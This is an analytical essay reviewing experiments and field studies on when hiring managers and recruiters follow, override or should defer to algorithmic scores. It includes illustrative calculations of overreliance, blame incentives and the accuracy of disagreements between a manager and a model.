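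Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three tools. Those with a tool read in the instructions how often it was right, and could try it on eight applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The table shows the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. For each tool, the accuracy and time figures are the average for recruiters without a tool plus that tool's estimated effect.

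| Accuracy of the tool | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' own accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters followed better tools more often, which is reasonable. But those with the 85 per cent tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 per cent tool, and did not make better decisions. Dell'Acqua concludes that a good tool can make people stop paying attention.

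He explains this with a simple model. A tool gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is *a*. The signal is worthless when *a* is 1 and becomes more informative as *a* increases. If a share *p* of all candidates is suitable, the probability that this one is suitable is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can rely on this probability or examine the application properly. In the model, a proper examination always reveals whether the candidate is suitable, but it takes effort equivalent to *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Examining the application is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose that half the candidates are suitable, that C is 0.1 and that the signal is 0.8. With a precision of 2, P is 0.80, so the recruiter examines the application and decides correctly. With a precision of 3, P is 0.94, so the recruiter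 skips the examination and has a 6 per cent chance of deciding wrongly about this candidate, despite having a better tool.

The argument assumes that a proper examination always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua says the basic tension would remain if examination only improved accuracy. But the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72 per cent of the time, and if a careful reader can do no better, relying on a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time is no mistake.

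The evidence for worse decisions is also thin. Recruiters with the 75 per cent tool and those with the 85 per cent tool differed in accuracy by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Only a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it shows a difference, and that difference is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The evidence for the extra time is much stronger, although the recruiters who took longer did not open significantly more sections of the applications.

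The reported averages for the 75 per cent tool are also odd. Recruiters reportedly followed it only 53 per cent of the time, yet were right in 75 per cent of cases. To do that, they would have had to override more than nine in ten of its mistakes while rejecting about three in ten of its correct recommendations. People who are wrong 28 per cent of the time on their own would not normally spot errors so well.

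Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The 85 per cent tool would have been right that often without supervision, but recruiters who used it were right 74 per cent of the time. Their interventions made the result worse, so in his view they relied on the tool too little. He also notes that the instructions described the better tool more warmly and gave it a higher accuracy figure, so nobody can tell which of the two changed the recruiters' behaviour. He expects the finding about time to replicate, but not the one about accuracy.

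In the working paper, recruiters with the high-quality AI were about two points more accurate than those without AI, a difference too small to be significant. The paper therefore does not support the claim, which Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

The recruiters with the near-perfect tool knew that it was almost never wrong, yet they overrode it about 15 per cent of the time, and nearly every override was a mistake. They showed algorithm aversion, while their colleagues supposedly trusted their tools too much. Experience seems to have made the aversion worse, since the near-perfect tool raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among more experienced ones.

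### Managers who refuse

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm err avoided using it, even when avoiding it was a mistake. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. In 2018 they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Neither study tested HR software, so it is unclear whether managers would treat ratings of their own staff the same way.

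UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's rating of how well the employee dealt with customers. The rating was randomly set to high or low. About 60 per cent of the managers who saw a high rating used it, compared with about 42 per cent of those who saw a low one.

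Managers who rejected low ratings tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and did not seem to have found a technical fault in the ratings. Managers have always tended to rate people generously for this reason, and an algorithm they are free to ignore does not stop them. It might even make generous ratings look more objective, because an algorithm now supports the favourable ones. But the employee was invented and had no true level of performance, so the experiment cannot show that managers were wrong to reject a low rating.

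The researchers then gave some managers control over the algorithm. Letting managers adjust the final rating made no difference to their use of low ratings, in contrast to what Dietvorst and his colleagues had found for forecasts. But when managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, the use of low ratings rose to 63 per cent. According to UNSW Business School, these managers felt that they understood how the algorithm reasoned, and this feeling explained the increase better than their sense of autonomy or the time they spent on it. A simpler explanation may be that changing the weights can change the rating, so some managers accepted the algorithm after making it less harsh.

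Professionals also resisted advice in a much larger experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

The European Commission's own accounts of this experiment give different impressions. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both can be true if the overseers seldom followed either AI. The advice had some effect, since decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced the outcome. Wilson and colleagues' participants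 had no clear preference on average until they saw the AI's recommendations, whereas the European professionals already had preferences and largely kept them.

### What makes people follow or refuse

The most plausible explanation for these differences is how much information people have besides the score. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified, so the résumés gave participants no reason to disagree with the AI. The students who judged a colleague's lateness had a firm view and mostly kept it, but on the unproven accusation they shifted their judgments a long way towards the algorithm's. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when the task was easy. If this explanation is right, line managers would follow scores more closely when screening strangers than when evaluating people they have worked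 with for years.

Whether people follow a score also depends on whether they will have to deal with the person it rates. The students accepted harsh advice about people they would never meet, while the managers in the UNSW experiment rejected low ratings because they were thinking of an employee they would have to face. But a manager may also follow a score to avoid being blamed for departing from it. None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk.

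People follow a score less once they notice something wrong with it. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed this for ordinary mistakes, and Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on recommendations they recognised as biased. In real hiring, though, managers seldom learn that a model has wrongly rejected someone, so they may keep trusting a model that regularly rejects good candidates.

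These experiments provide less evidence about interpretability than about any other factor. Wilson and colleagues, Bartosiak and Modlinski, and Dell'Acqua all found that people act on recommendations without knowing how a model produced them. But none of them gave another group the same recommendations from a model it could understand, so their results do not show that opacity makes people more compliant. In the UNSW experiment, which comes closest to this comparison, managers who felt they understood the algorithm used its unwelcome ratings more. Among managers who received a high rating, the kind of control they had over the algorithm did not affect how many used it. Opacity may therefore make managers more likely to reject an unwelcome score, but make little difference when they like the result or have no opinion.

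Nobody seems to have repeated Wilson and colleagues' experiment with professional recruiters. A newer study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), follows recruiters in their normal work and examines gender bias on a recruiting platform. For each job, the recruiter decides whether to look at the AI's recommendations or skip them and search by hand. This choice often depends on the industry and on how difficult the recruiter thinks the job will be to fill. Recruiters who look at the recommendations can still add candidates from their own search.

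In most of the experiments above, by contrast, the recommendation was already on the screen, so the results apply best to people who have decided to look at a score or whose software shows it to them anyway. The field evidence is also harder to interpret because recruiters can choose when to consult the AI. If they consult it mainly for difficult jobs, the candidates they choose with its help will differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the AI.

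## Why do managers feel they must follow the score?

A manager may follow a score they distrust because refusing would take too long or because they fear the consequences, whereas people in an experiment can ignore a recommendation without explaining themselves to anyone. Several pressures could lead managers to do this, but researchers have studied some much better than others.

The most obvious reason is an instruction to use the tool. Ochmann, Zilker and Laumer (2021), in *The evaluation of the black box problem for AI-based recommendations*, distinguish voluntary use, in which recruiters may ignore a recommendation, from mandatory use. In their example of mandatory use, a program reads CVs and recruiters have to accept its selection instead of reading the CVs themselves, even if they do not understand the selection and will have to answer for it.

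Ochmann and her co-authors interviewed 21 German experts, nine of them from recruiting, seven from AI and five from law or data protection. The interviewees considered the black-box problem serious, especially when using the system was mandatory. One pointed out that the recruiter in the end has to answer for the decision.

Opacity therefore made these experts less willing to accept a score. It could still make managers obey, because recruiters can dislike a score and follow it anyway, and they have little choice when they are required to use it. The interviews were about attitudes, not about what recruiters had done with actual scores, and at least one interviewee was only imagining working with such a system. Ochmann and colleagues present their two conclusions as propositions that still need a quantitative test. They also acknowledge that most of their interviewees dealt with AI or other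 new technology every day and may have been unusually aware of the problem.

### Caseload and time

A manager who spends four minutes reading each of 200 applications carefully needs more than 13 hours to finish. Recruiters who worked without a tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment averaged 20 seconds per application, and at that pace 200 applications take 67 minutes. A manager with one free afternoon will probably read the applications that the model recommends and leave the rest unread, following the score on perhaps 180 people without forming any opinion of them.

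One of Ochmann's interviewees also said that when thousands apply to a large corporation, people cannot match skills to jobs as quickly as AI can, though he or she thought AI inferior to people in intuition and perception. Neither Dell'Acqua nor Wilson and colleagues tested this opinion, because they did not vary the workload. People also skip the check for reasons other than lack of time, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on the same number of applications when their tool was better.

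The tool may add to the time pressure. An employer that buys it to save work may plan its staffing around those savings, and a manager who still reads every file will then fall behind colleagues who don't.

### The belief that a number is objective

Vendors often advertise their scores as fairer and more consistent than human judgement. Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, quote one provider's promise that an automated process screens all candidates against the same criteria. This may well be true, but the criteria could still be bad. A model that marks down everyone from a particular college, for example, still applies the same criteria to every candidate. Leicht-Deobald and his co-authors argue that the appearance of objectivity makes it difficult for an HR manager to hire anyone other than the person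 the model suggests.

People's judgements also go into the score. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years studying the developers of a hiring model at a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the experts "out the loop", but went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. The study appears to be the ethnography that Charlwood and Guenole recount, in which HR specialists successfully insisted on their role. A manager who regards the score as data and their own view as mere opinion may be comparing two human judgements, one of them expressed as a number. But the ethnography followed developers, so it does not show whether the managers who later received the scores believed in them.

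In a 2015 survey by the consultancy KPMG, a majority of executives, most of them in HR, doubted that analytics would benefit the HR function, but most of these sceptics still planned to expand its use. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, who cite the survey, attribute this to social pressure, because leaders may think that every other company already uses analytics. Managers in the OECD's survey disagreed about whether such tools reduce bias, and so did the experts whom Ochmann and her co-authors interviewed. One expert expected AI to help people overcome their biases if the data were good, while another insisted that an algorithm is not objective.

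### What an override can cost

Some managers can accept a score with one click but must give a written reason to override it. Justifying an override is especially hard with a black-box model, because the manager cannot point to the step that went wrong and can only argue from what they know about the person. It is unclear how many employers have such a rule. Software can have a similar effect without one if accepting a suggestion takes less work than rejecting it, as it did in Bartosiak and Modlinski's experiment.

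The written reason also stays on file, which matters if the decision turns out badly. A manager who followed the score can say that they used the tool the company bought. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues suggest there is hardly a better way to explain a risky decision to colleagues or shareholders than to point to sophisticated and expensive software. A manager who overrode the score has no such excuse, and anyone who reads the file can see that the decision went against the score. School principals in Houston faced this kind of pressure over a vendor's scores for their teachers.

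A simple calculation shows how much this imbalance could matter. All the figures in it are invented. Let *p* be the probability, in the manager's own estimation, that the score is wrong. *F* is the blame for following a wrong score, *O* is the blame for overriding a right one, and *c* is the cost of justifying an override. Following the score then costs the manager *pF* on average, while overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*O* + *c*. A manager who only wants to avoid trouble overrides if

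pF > (1 − p)O + c

or, rearranged, if

p > (O + c) / (F + O)

| Blame for following a wrong score (F) | Blame for overriding a right score (O) | Cost of justifying an override (c) | How sure the manager must be that the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | over 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | over 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | over 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | over 90% |

In the last row, a manager who is 85 per cent sure that a score is wrong will still follow it. If their estimates are accurate, about 85 of every 100 scores they follow in such cases will be wrong. This is overreliance as defined above, but the manager isn't gullible and may not trust the model at all. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell this manager from one who believed every score.

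The burden of justifying an override can also be enough by itself to prevent one. If *c* is greater than *F*, the manager will follow even a score they know to be wrong. This could easily happen where everybody follows the scores and nobody gets into trouble for it.

The calculation leaves out conscience and the manager's own interest in a good decision. A line manager has to work with the person they hire. Suppose any wrong decision, whether or not it follows the score, adds 5 units of extra work and frustration for the manager. The certainty they need in the last row then falls from 90 to about 63 per cent. HR staff who never see the new employee again have less of this incentive, so they probably override scores less often than line managers do. None of the studies described so far has compared the two groups.

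### Wrong rejections that nobody discovers

Managers can be blamed only for mistakes that somebody notices, and employers seldom learn of a wrong rejection. If employers discover only one in ten, the expected blame for following the score is 0.1 × *pF*. Even if the employer blames both kinds of mistake equally and asks for no written reasons, the manager has to be about 91 per cent sure before inviting a rejected applicant. With the figures from the last row of the table, the manager never invites one, however sure they are.

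If the model recommends an applicant whom the manager wants to turn down, however, the manager's own mistake is the one that would probably stay hidden. With the same figures, the manager needs to be only about 64 per cent sure. Managers under this kind of pressure would therefore turn down recommended applicants more readily than they would accept rejected ones. Fewer suitable people would get through than if managers always followed the score or judged every case on its merits.

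There is little direct evidence that managers behave like this. One of Ochmann's interviewees wanted users to be able to question the system when it had filtered out a candidate, so at least one expert felt the lack of this information. The pressure should be weaker in performance reviews, where an employee with an unfairly low rating is still around to complain. Managers in the UNSW experiment who rejected low ratings tended to worry about their relationship with the employee.

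### An experiment on avoiding blame

People might also hand a decision to an algorithm because they do not want to be responsible for it. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people do this more readily when the decision is unpleasant. Its 288 participants, mostly students and young professionals in Germany, completed an online experiment in spring 2018. Each imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants.

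Some participants read that the company would promote everyone above an unknown threshold, while the others read that it would dismiss everyone below an unknown threshold. They could make the ten predictions themselves or leave them all to an algorithm. Before choosing, some participants completed ten practice rounds that showed the algorithm's predictions next to the employees' true scores. The table shows how many participants chose the algorithm.

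| | No practice rounds | Practice rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissal | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Maasland and Weißmüller had expected participants to delegate dismissals more often than promotions. They found that 25 per cent delegated dismissals and 21 per cent delegated promotions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). When they controlled for participants' confidence in the algorithm and in human forecasts, the estimated difference reversed but was still not significant. The abstract mentions a tendency to delegate dismissals, which makes the result sound more favourable to the theory than it was.

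Only 23 per cent of participants used the algorithm, and the practice rounds cut the share from 30 to 15 per cent. Its predictions were wrong by 20 points on average and human predictions by almost 21, so participants lost little accuracy by refusing it. Participants with more confidence in the algorithm delegated to it more often. But they rated their confidence only after the task, and those who had chosen the algorithm may have wanted to justify their choice.

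The experiment is evidence against the idea that people turn to an algorithm as soon as a decision becomes unpleasant. It is a weaker test of the blame calculation. The employees were fictional, no superior would ask questions, and participants predicted scores without having to dismiss anyone in person. They also chose whether to delegate before seeing any recommendation for the employees they had to judge. A manager who already has a score has to decide whether to contradict it openly, which may be much more uncomfortable than declining to use the tool. Maasland and Weißmüller did not measure how much blame people expect for an override, and neither did the other experiments described so far, so the value of 4 for *O* is a guess.

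### Integrity and compliance

Leicht-Deobald and colleagues argue that organisations need both personal integrity and compliance, but that algorithm-based HR decisions shift the balance towards compliance. They define personal integrity as consistency between a person's convictions, words and actions, and compliance as conforming to rules that the organisation enforces through monitoring, incentives and sanctions. Their main concern is employees' integrity, although much of the argument also applies to managers.

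People in organisations normally work out what a situation means by talking about it and drawing on their experience and values. Simple statistics can help because they leave the interpretation open. A recommendation already contains an interpretation, and the more definite it is, the less it leaves managers to discuss. If managers also believe that the model is more accurate than they are, they cannot easily argue with a recommendation whose reasoning they cannot follow. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues suggest that people may even submit to it willingly, to avoid being held accountable for human error.

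They also argue that models lack moral imagination, the ability to see a dilemma differently and find a new way out of it. Suppose a manager has to dismiss one of two employees. The manager might ask whether both would rather work shorter hours, but a ranking of the two does not include this option. A manager who simply follows the ranking may never think of it.

In the extreme case, managers become mere "decision-announcers". Leicht-Deobald and colleagues cite a 2016 argument by Parry, Cohen and Bhattacharya that this could be an advantage, because staff might accept an unwelcome decision more easily from a neutral source. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues reply that such a decision may seem legitimate only because nobody can question a black box's reasoning. They fear that employees will then stop speaking up about practices they believe are wrong.

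Most of this is theory. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues did not study any managers, and some of the research they cite fits their argument badly. In a 2018 experiment, people found hiring decisions and performance evaluations less fair and less trustworthy when an algorithm made them, so a manager who blames the algorithm for an unwelcome decision may not make it any easier to accept. In a case study of Uber, drivers did not simply comply with the algorithm's decisions but resisted and manipulated them. A 1994 study supports the argument better, finding that simple computer-based decision aids gave people an illusion of control and led them to overestimate their own performance. But overconfidence is not the same as a loss of integrity. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues also say there was no reason to assume that blind faith in algorithms had yet become as strong as the attitude they describe.

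One piece of evidence about managers is a remark by Teri Morse, vice-president of recruiting at Xerox Services, which used a model to score applicants for call-centre jobs. In a 2013 article, she said that "some of our hiring managers don't even want to interview anymore". This is one executive's impression, and it does not sound as if the managers were under pressure. They may have been glad to skip the interviews.

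It is also not always bad if a score prevents managers from acting on their convictions. If personal integrity means acting on one's convictions, a manager who overrides a fair score because they prefer applicants of their own sex has it. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues acknowledge that the convictions themselves still need ethical evaluation. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, European professionals' prejudices influenced their decisions even when the AI was fair.

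### Judgement that managers no longer practise

Hiring managers who give up interviewing lose practice in judging people. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues argue that people often learn from their own errors. A manager who always follows the score makes few such errors to learn from. Over time, the manager may become worse at recognising a wrong score and will seldom be sure enough to override one. As the manager's judgement declines, following the score becomes more reasonable, so the habit would be hard to reverse.

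This is plausible, but Leicht-Deobald and colleagues offer no measurements. The experiments described so far cannot show a gradual loss of skill either, because none tested the same managers' unaided judgement before and after months of using a tool. It is also unclear how much skill managers have to lose. Even without a model, they don't find out which rejections were wrong, so experience may never have taught them much about the people they turned away.

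### How managers say they keep control

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, describe managers who do not feel controlled by a score. They invited 1,256 top managers at large Italian firms, and 122 senior professionals took part. The researchers call the answers interviews, but participants wrote them in response to ten open questions sent by e-mail. The participants worked in many industries and described AI-assisted decisions in general, not only those about staff.

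These managers reported keeping control at several points. Some withhold certain data from the system or insist that a person can always stop it. They compare its suggestions with past outcomes and expert opinion. One said they sometimes ignore suggestions that are not wrong but do not fit the organisation's goals, and another would reject any choice whose ethical logic they could not explain. Many let AI act alone only in predictable situations and keep the most important decisions for themselves.

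Some of the organisations that Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis describe use "why-not logs" and templates in which managers explain why they overrode the AI. They count these among the practices that protect managers' independence, whereas in the blame calculation, having to write down a reason discourages overrides. Both can be right, because a manager who expects a fair hearing may welcome the chance to put their reasons on record. If managers must also give reasons for following a score, the requirement applies equally to both choices and no longer favours compliance. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis recommend recording the reasons for every decision, but they did not measure whether people with such templates override more or less often.

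There is good reason to doubt that ordinary line managers have as much freedom. All the participants were top managers or executives, who may well write the rules that others have to follow. They were also describing their own conduct, and people can describe themselves too favorably, as the contradictory answers in the 2026 layoff poll suggest. The article also gives the number of themes in the answers as 23, 18 and 17 in different places, so its counts of how often each theme came up deserve little weight.

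Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis themselves warn of "symbolic autonomy", in which managers keep their discretion in principle but have little in practice. They suspect that as AI systems improve, managers may feel a growing need to defend their independence while their influence declines. Such a manager could have given the same answers to the ten questions as one who regularly overrides the system.

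## When is a manager right to defer to a score he cannot explain?

A manager who follows a score only to stay out of trouble may still be making the best decision available. That depends on how often the score is right and how often the manager would be right without it. A manager can in principle measure both from results, without understanding how the model works.

### Formulas against experts

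The case for deference is older than machine learning. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the mechanical method, a formula combines test results, interview ratings and other data in the same way for everyone, sometimes just by adding them up. In the holistic method, an expert reviews the data and forms an overall judgement.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of employees and students. Each study tested predictions made by a formula and by experts against the same outcome. The experts had all the information the formula used, and often more. The table shows how closely each method's predictions for employees matched later outcomes, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

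| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A formula fitted to one group of people partly fits coincidences in that group, so it predicts less accurately for the next group. The strictest estimate corrects for this. After the correction, experts still predict job performance less accurately than the formula does, but they no longer do worse at predicting advancement. The training result comes from only 188 people.

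Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30 per cent of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection procedure if experts rather than a formula combine the data. But the formulas did not predict job performance especially well either. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with performance, which accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation.

Inconsistency is the most likely reason for the experts' poor results. An expert may give the same fact, such as a candidate's work history, more weight in one file than in the next. Earlier research found that a formula derived from an expert's own past judgements predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's usual weights every time. On average, the experts' additional insights were worth little or nothing. A manager's feeling that a candidate is somehow different is therefore a poor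 reason to override a good score.

### Managers who overruled a job test

The workplace studies in this meta-analysis date from 1969 to 2003, and they compared experts with simple formulas. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied managers who received scores from a black-box model at 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. A vendor had worked out which answers were associated with later success in the job, and its proprietary algorithm gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

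The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which made it possible to compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. This was valuable to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. The data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the possible exceptions. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people whose tenure was 6 to 7 per cent shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires.

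Managers who made many exceptions may have done so because their green applicants happened to be weak. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds the manager had preferred to them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer than the preferred reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4 per cent longer than preferred yellows, but this estimate is too imprecise to mean much. In the six firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

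This is strong evidence, although nobody assigned the exceptions at random. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after better-scoring applicants declined. The study does not show that firms should forbid overrides, because none of them tried it. The HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own impressions to be worth more in complex jobs.

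### Newer experiments in real hiring

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested a machine-learning model at a large company by having it randomly override experienced screeners' decisions about which applicants for software engineering jobs to interview. Applicants chosen only by the model were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those chosen by both the model and the screeners. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill found no group of candidates for whom the screeners' judgement was better. This is a working paper about one company, and people still conducted the interviews that decided who got an offer.

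Newer experiments with language models, which are often cited in favour of automated hiring, don't test deference to a score. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview alongside standardised test results and made every hiring decision.

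Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human interviewer, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 per cent more likely to be hired and stay for at least a month. The recruiters scored AI-led interviews higher, but the extra offers do not seem to have gone to worse people. Among those who accepted an offer, applicants interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to still be employed a month later. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

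In this experiment, the AI gathered information and people evaluated it. Kuncel and colleagues recommend the opposite, because they think experts collect information well but combine it badly. The experiment is good evidence that software can conduct an interview, but it does not show that a manager should accept software's assessment of a candidate.

In *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), all 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI-led interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report, which rated each skill and gave a total score. The hiring manager who conducted the final interview did not know which recruiters had seen the reports. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed the final interview, compared with 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it. The difference is only just statistically significant, and two of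 the researchers are affiliated with the vendor. Recruiters could combine the report with the résumé as they liked, so the experiment shows that the score was informative but not how closely they should have followed it.

### When the manager and the model disagree

The argument for deference is easiest to see in an invented example. A model is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and the manager in 70 per cent, and whether one is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is. Out of 1,000 decisions, they would get the following numbers right and wrong:

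| | Manager right | Manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 560 | 240 |
| Model wrong | 140 | 60 |

The manager and the model disagree 380 times, and the model is right in 240 of these cases, or 63 per cent. A manager who always overrides the model when they disagree makes 700 correct decisions, as many as without the model, while one who never overrides it makes 800.

In general, if the model's accuracy is *a* and the manager's is *m*, the model is right in this share of their disagreements:

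a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)]

This is more than half whenever *a* is greater than *m*. The manager should therefore not override the score just because they disagree with it, even if they feel fairly sure.

In practice, the manager and the model will often make the same mistakes, especially if the model was trained on the decisions of similar managers. The model still gets 100 more decisions right than the manager, so it must be right in most of the cases where they disagree. Its share of these cases is lowest, at 60 per cent, if the two never make the same mistake, and rises as their mistakes overlap. But the overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. If their errors are independent, both are right in 90 per cent of the cases where they agree (560 out of 620). If the manager repeats every one of the model's mistakes, this falls to 78 per cent (700 out of 900).

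Overriding the model improves accuracy only when the manager is right more than half the time. Suppose that in 40 of the 380 disagreements the manager knows a fact that the model lacks, such as an expired licence, and is right in 36 of them. By overriding the model only in those 40 cases, about one disagreement in ten, the manager gets 832 decisions right, which is more than either could alone.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be. Suppose half the applicants are suitable, and hiring an unsuitable person does twice as much damage as rejecting a suitable one. If the model recommends an applicant and the manager disagrees, the applicant has a 63 per cent chance of being suitable and a 37 per cent chance of being unsuitable. The manager should still reject the applicant, even though the model is probably right, because a bad hire would do twice the damage.

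### What the score predicts

All of this assumes that a score's accuracy is measured against performance in the job. The résumé model described earlier learned only which applicants recruiters had invited, so a manager who defers to it is deferring to those recruiters, whose judgement may be no better than the manager's own.

A model that learns from past selection can still improve on it. Cowgill's model learned to predict who would pass the company's interviews, yet it found more productive engineers. He attributes this to the inconsistency of the human screeners, who usually turned down people without the typical background but sometimes let one through. The model could learn from how those people did. If the screeners had always rejected such people, the model would have copied the prejudice. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) make a related criticism of standard hiring models, which select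 from groups with a proven track record and don't try out people from under-represented groups to learn how good they are.

Even a score that predicts performance depends on how the employer measures performance. Hoffman and colleagues mainly used how long people stayed in the job, which is a sensible measure for a call centre that loses half its staff in three months but would be a poor one for choosing a surgeon. Other studies use supervisors' ratings, so their formulas predict how a supervisor will rate the person.

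A score is harder to check in a performance review than in hiring. An applicant who is hired will later do well or badly, and the employer can compare that result with the score. A rating of last year's work often has no later result to compare it with, because the manager's own assessment is the usual standard. The studies in this section all concern selecting people for jobs, training or study, or their later advancement. None of them shows that a manager who has watched someone work for a year should defer to a score about that year.

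### Whether anyone checked it on these applicants

Validating a score means comparing it with the later results of people whose records the developers did not use in training. The comparison is most informative about similar people in similar jobs. In a separate analysis of past candidates, Aka and colleagues measured how often a model would rank a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI's report raised this from 62 to 79 per cent for junior posts and from 78 to 86 per cent for other posts. The report was therefore much more useful for assessing junior applicants than for assessing others.

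Validation can also become outdated, even for widely studied kinds of tests, so a vendor's model needs fresh checks too. Psychologists have long accepted that general cognitive ability predicts job performance, but the best-known data are more than 50 years old. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century and found an average correlation of only 0.16 before statistical corrections.

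Often nobody outside the vendor can check whether the scores are valid. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring models from the vendor pymetrics, had no external measure of how valid the models were or how good the applicants were. A line manager will rarely know more about such models than the researchers who studied them.

### Errors concentrated in one group

A model's average accuracy can hide cases in which a manager should override it. Suppose the model above is right about only 60 per cent of career changers, who make up a tenth of applicants, and 82 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. If the manager is right 70 per cent of the time about both groups, the model is right in only 39 per cent of their disagreements about career changers, so the manager should override it in those cases.

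Checking one group at a time may also miss disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service. The overall figures showed parity, but the audit found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one of the groups examined.

Managers cannot guess which group a model will disadvantage either. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment in which leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Karvonen and Marks, however, found a model that favoured Black candidates. But a biased model may be fairer than the people it replaces. Cowgill's model selected more women and members of racial minorities than the human screeners had, so a manager who overrode it to make the selection fairer might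 have made it less fair.

### From simple tests to opaque models

A manager can have good reason to defer to a score he cannot explain. The managers in *Discretion in Hiring* could not have explained a green score, but they would have done better to follow it more often. But a complex model may not be much more accurate than a simple one. Cowgill could recover 70 to 90 per cent of his model's benefit with a simple regression, although he warns that it may be impossible to find the right weights without building the complex model first.

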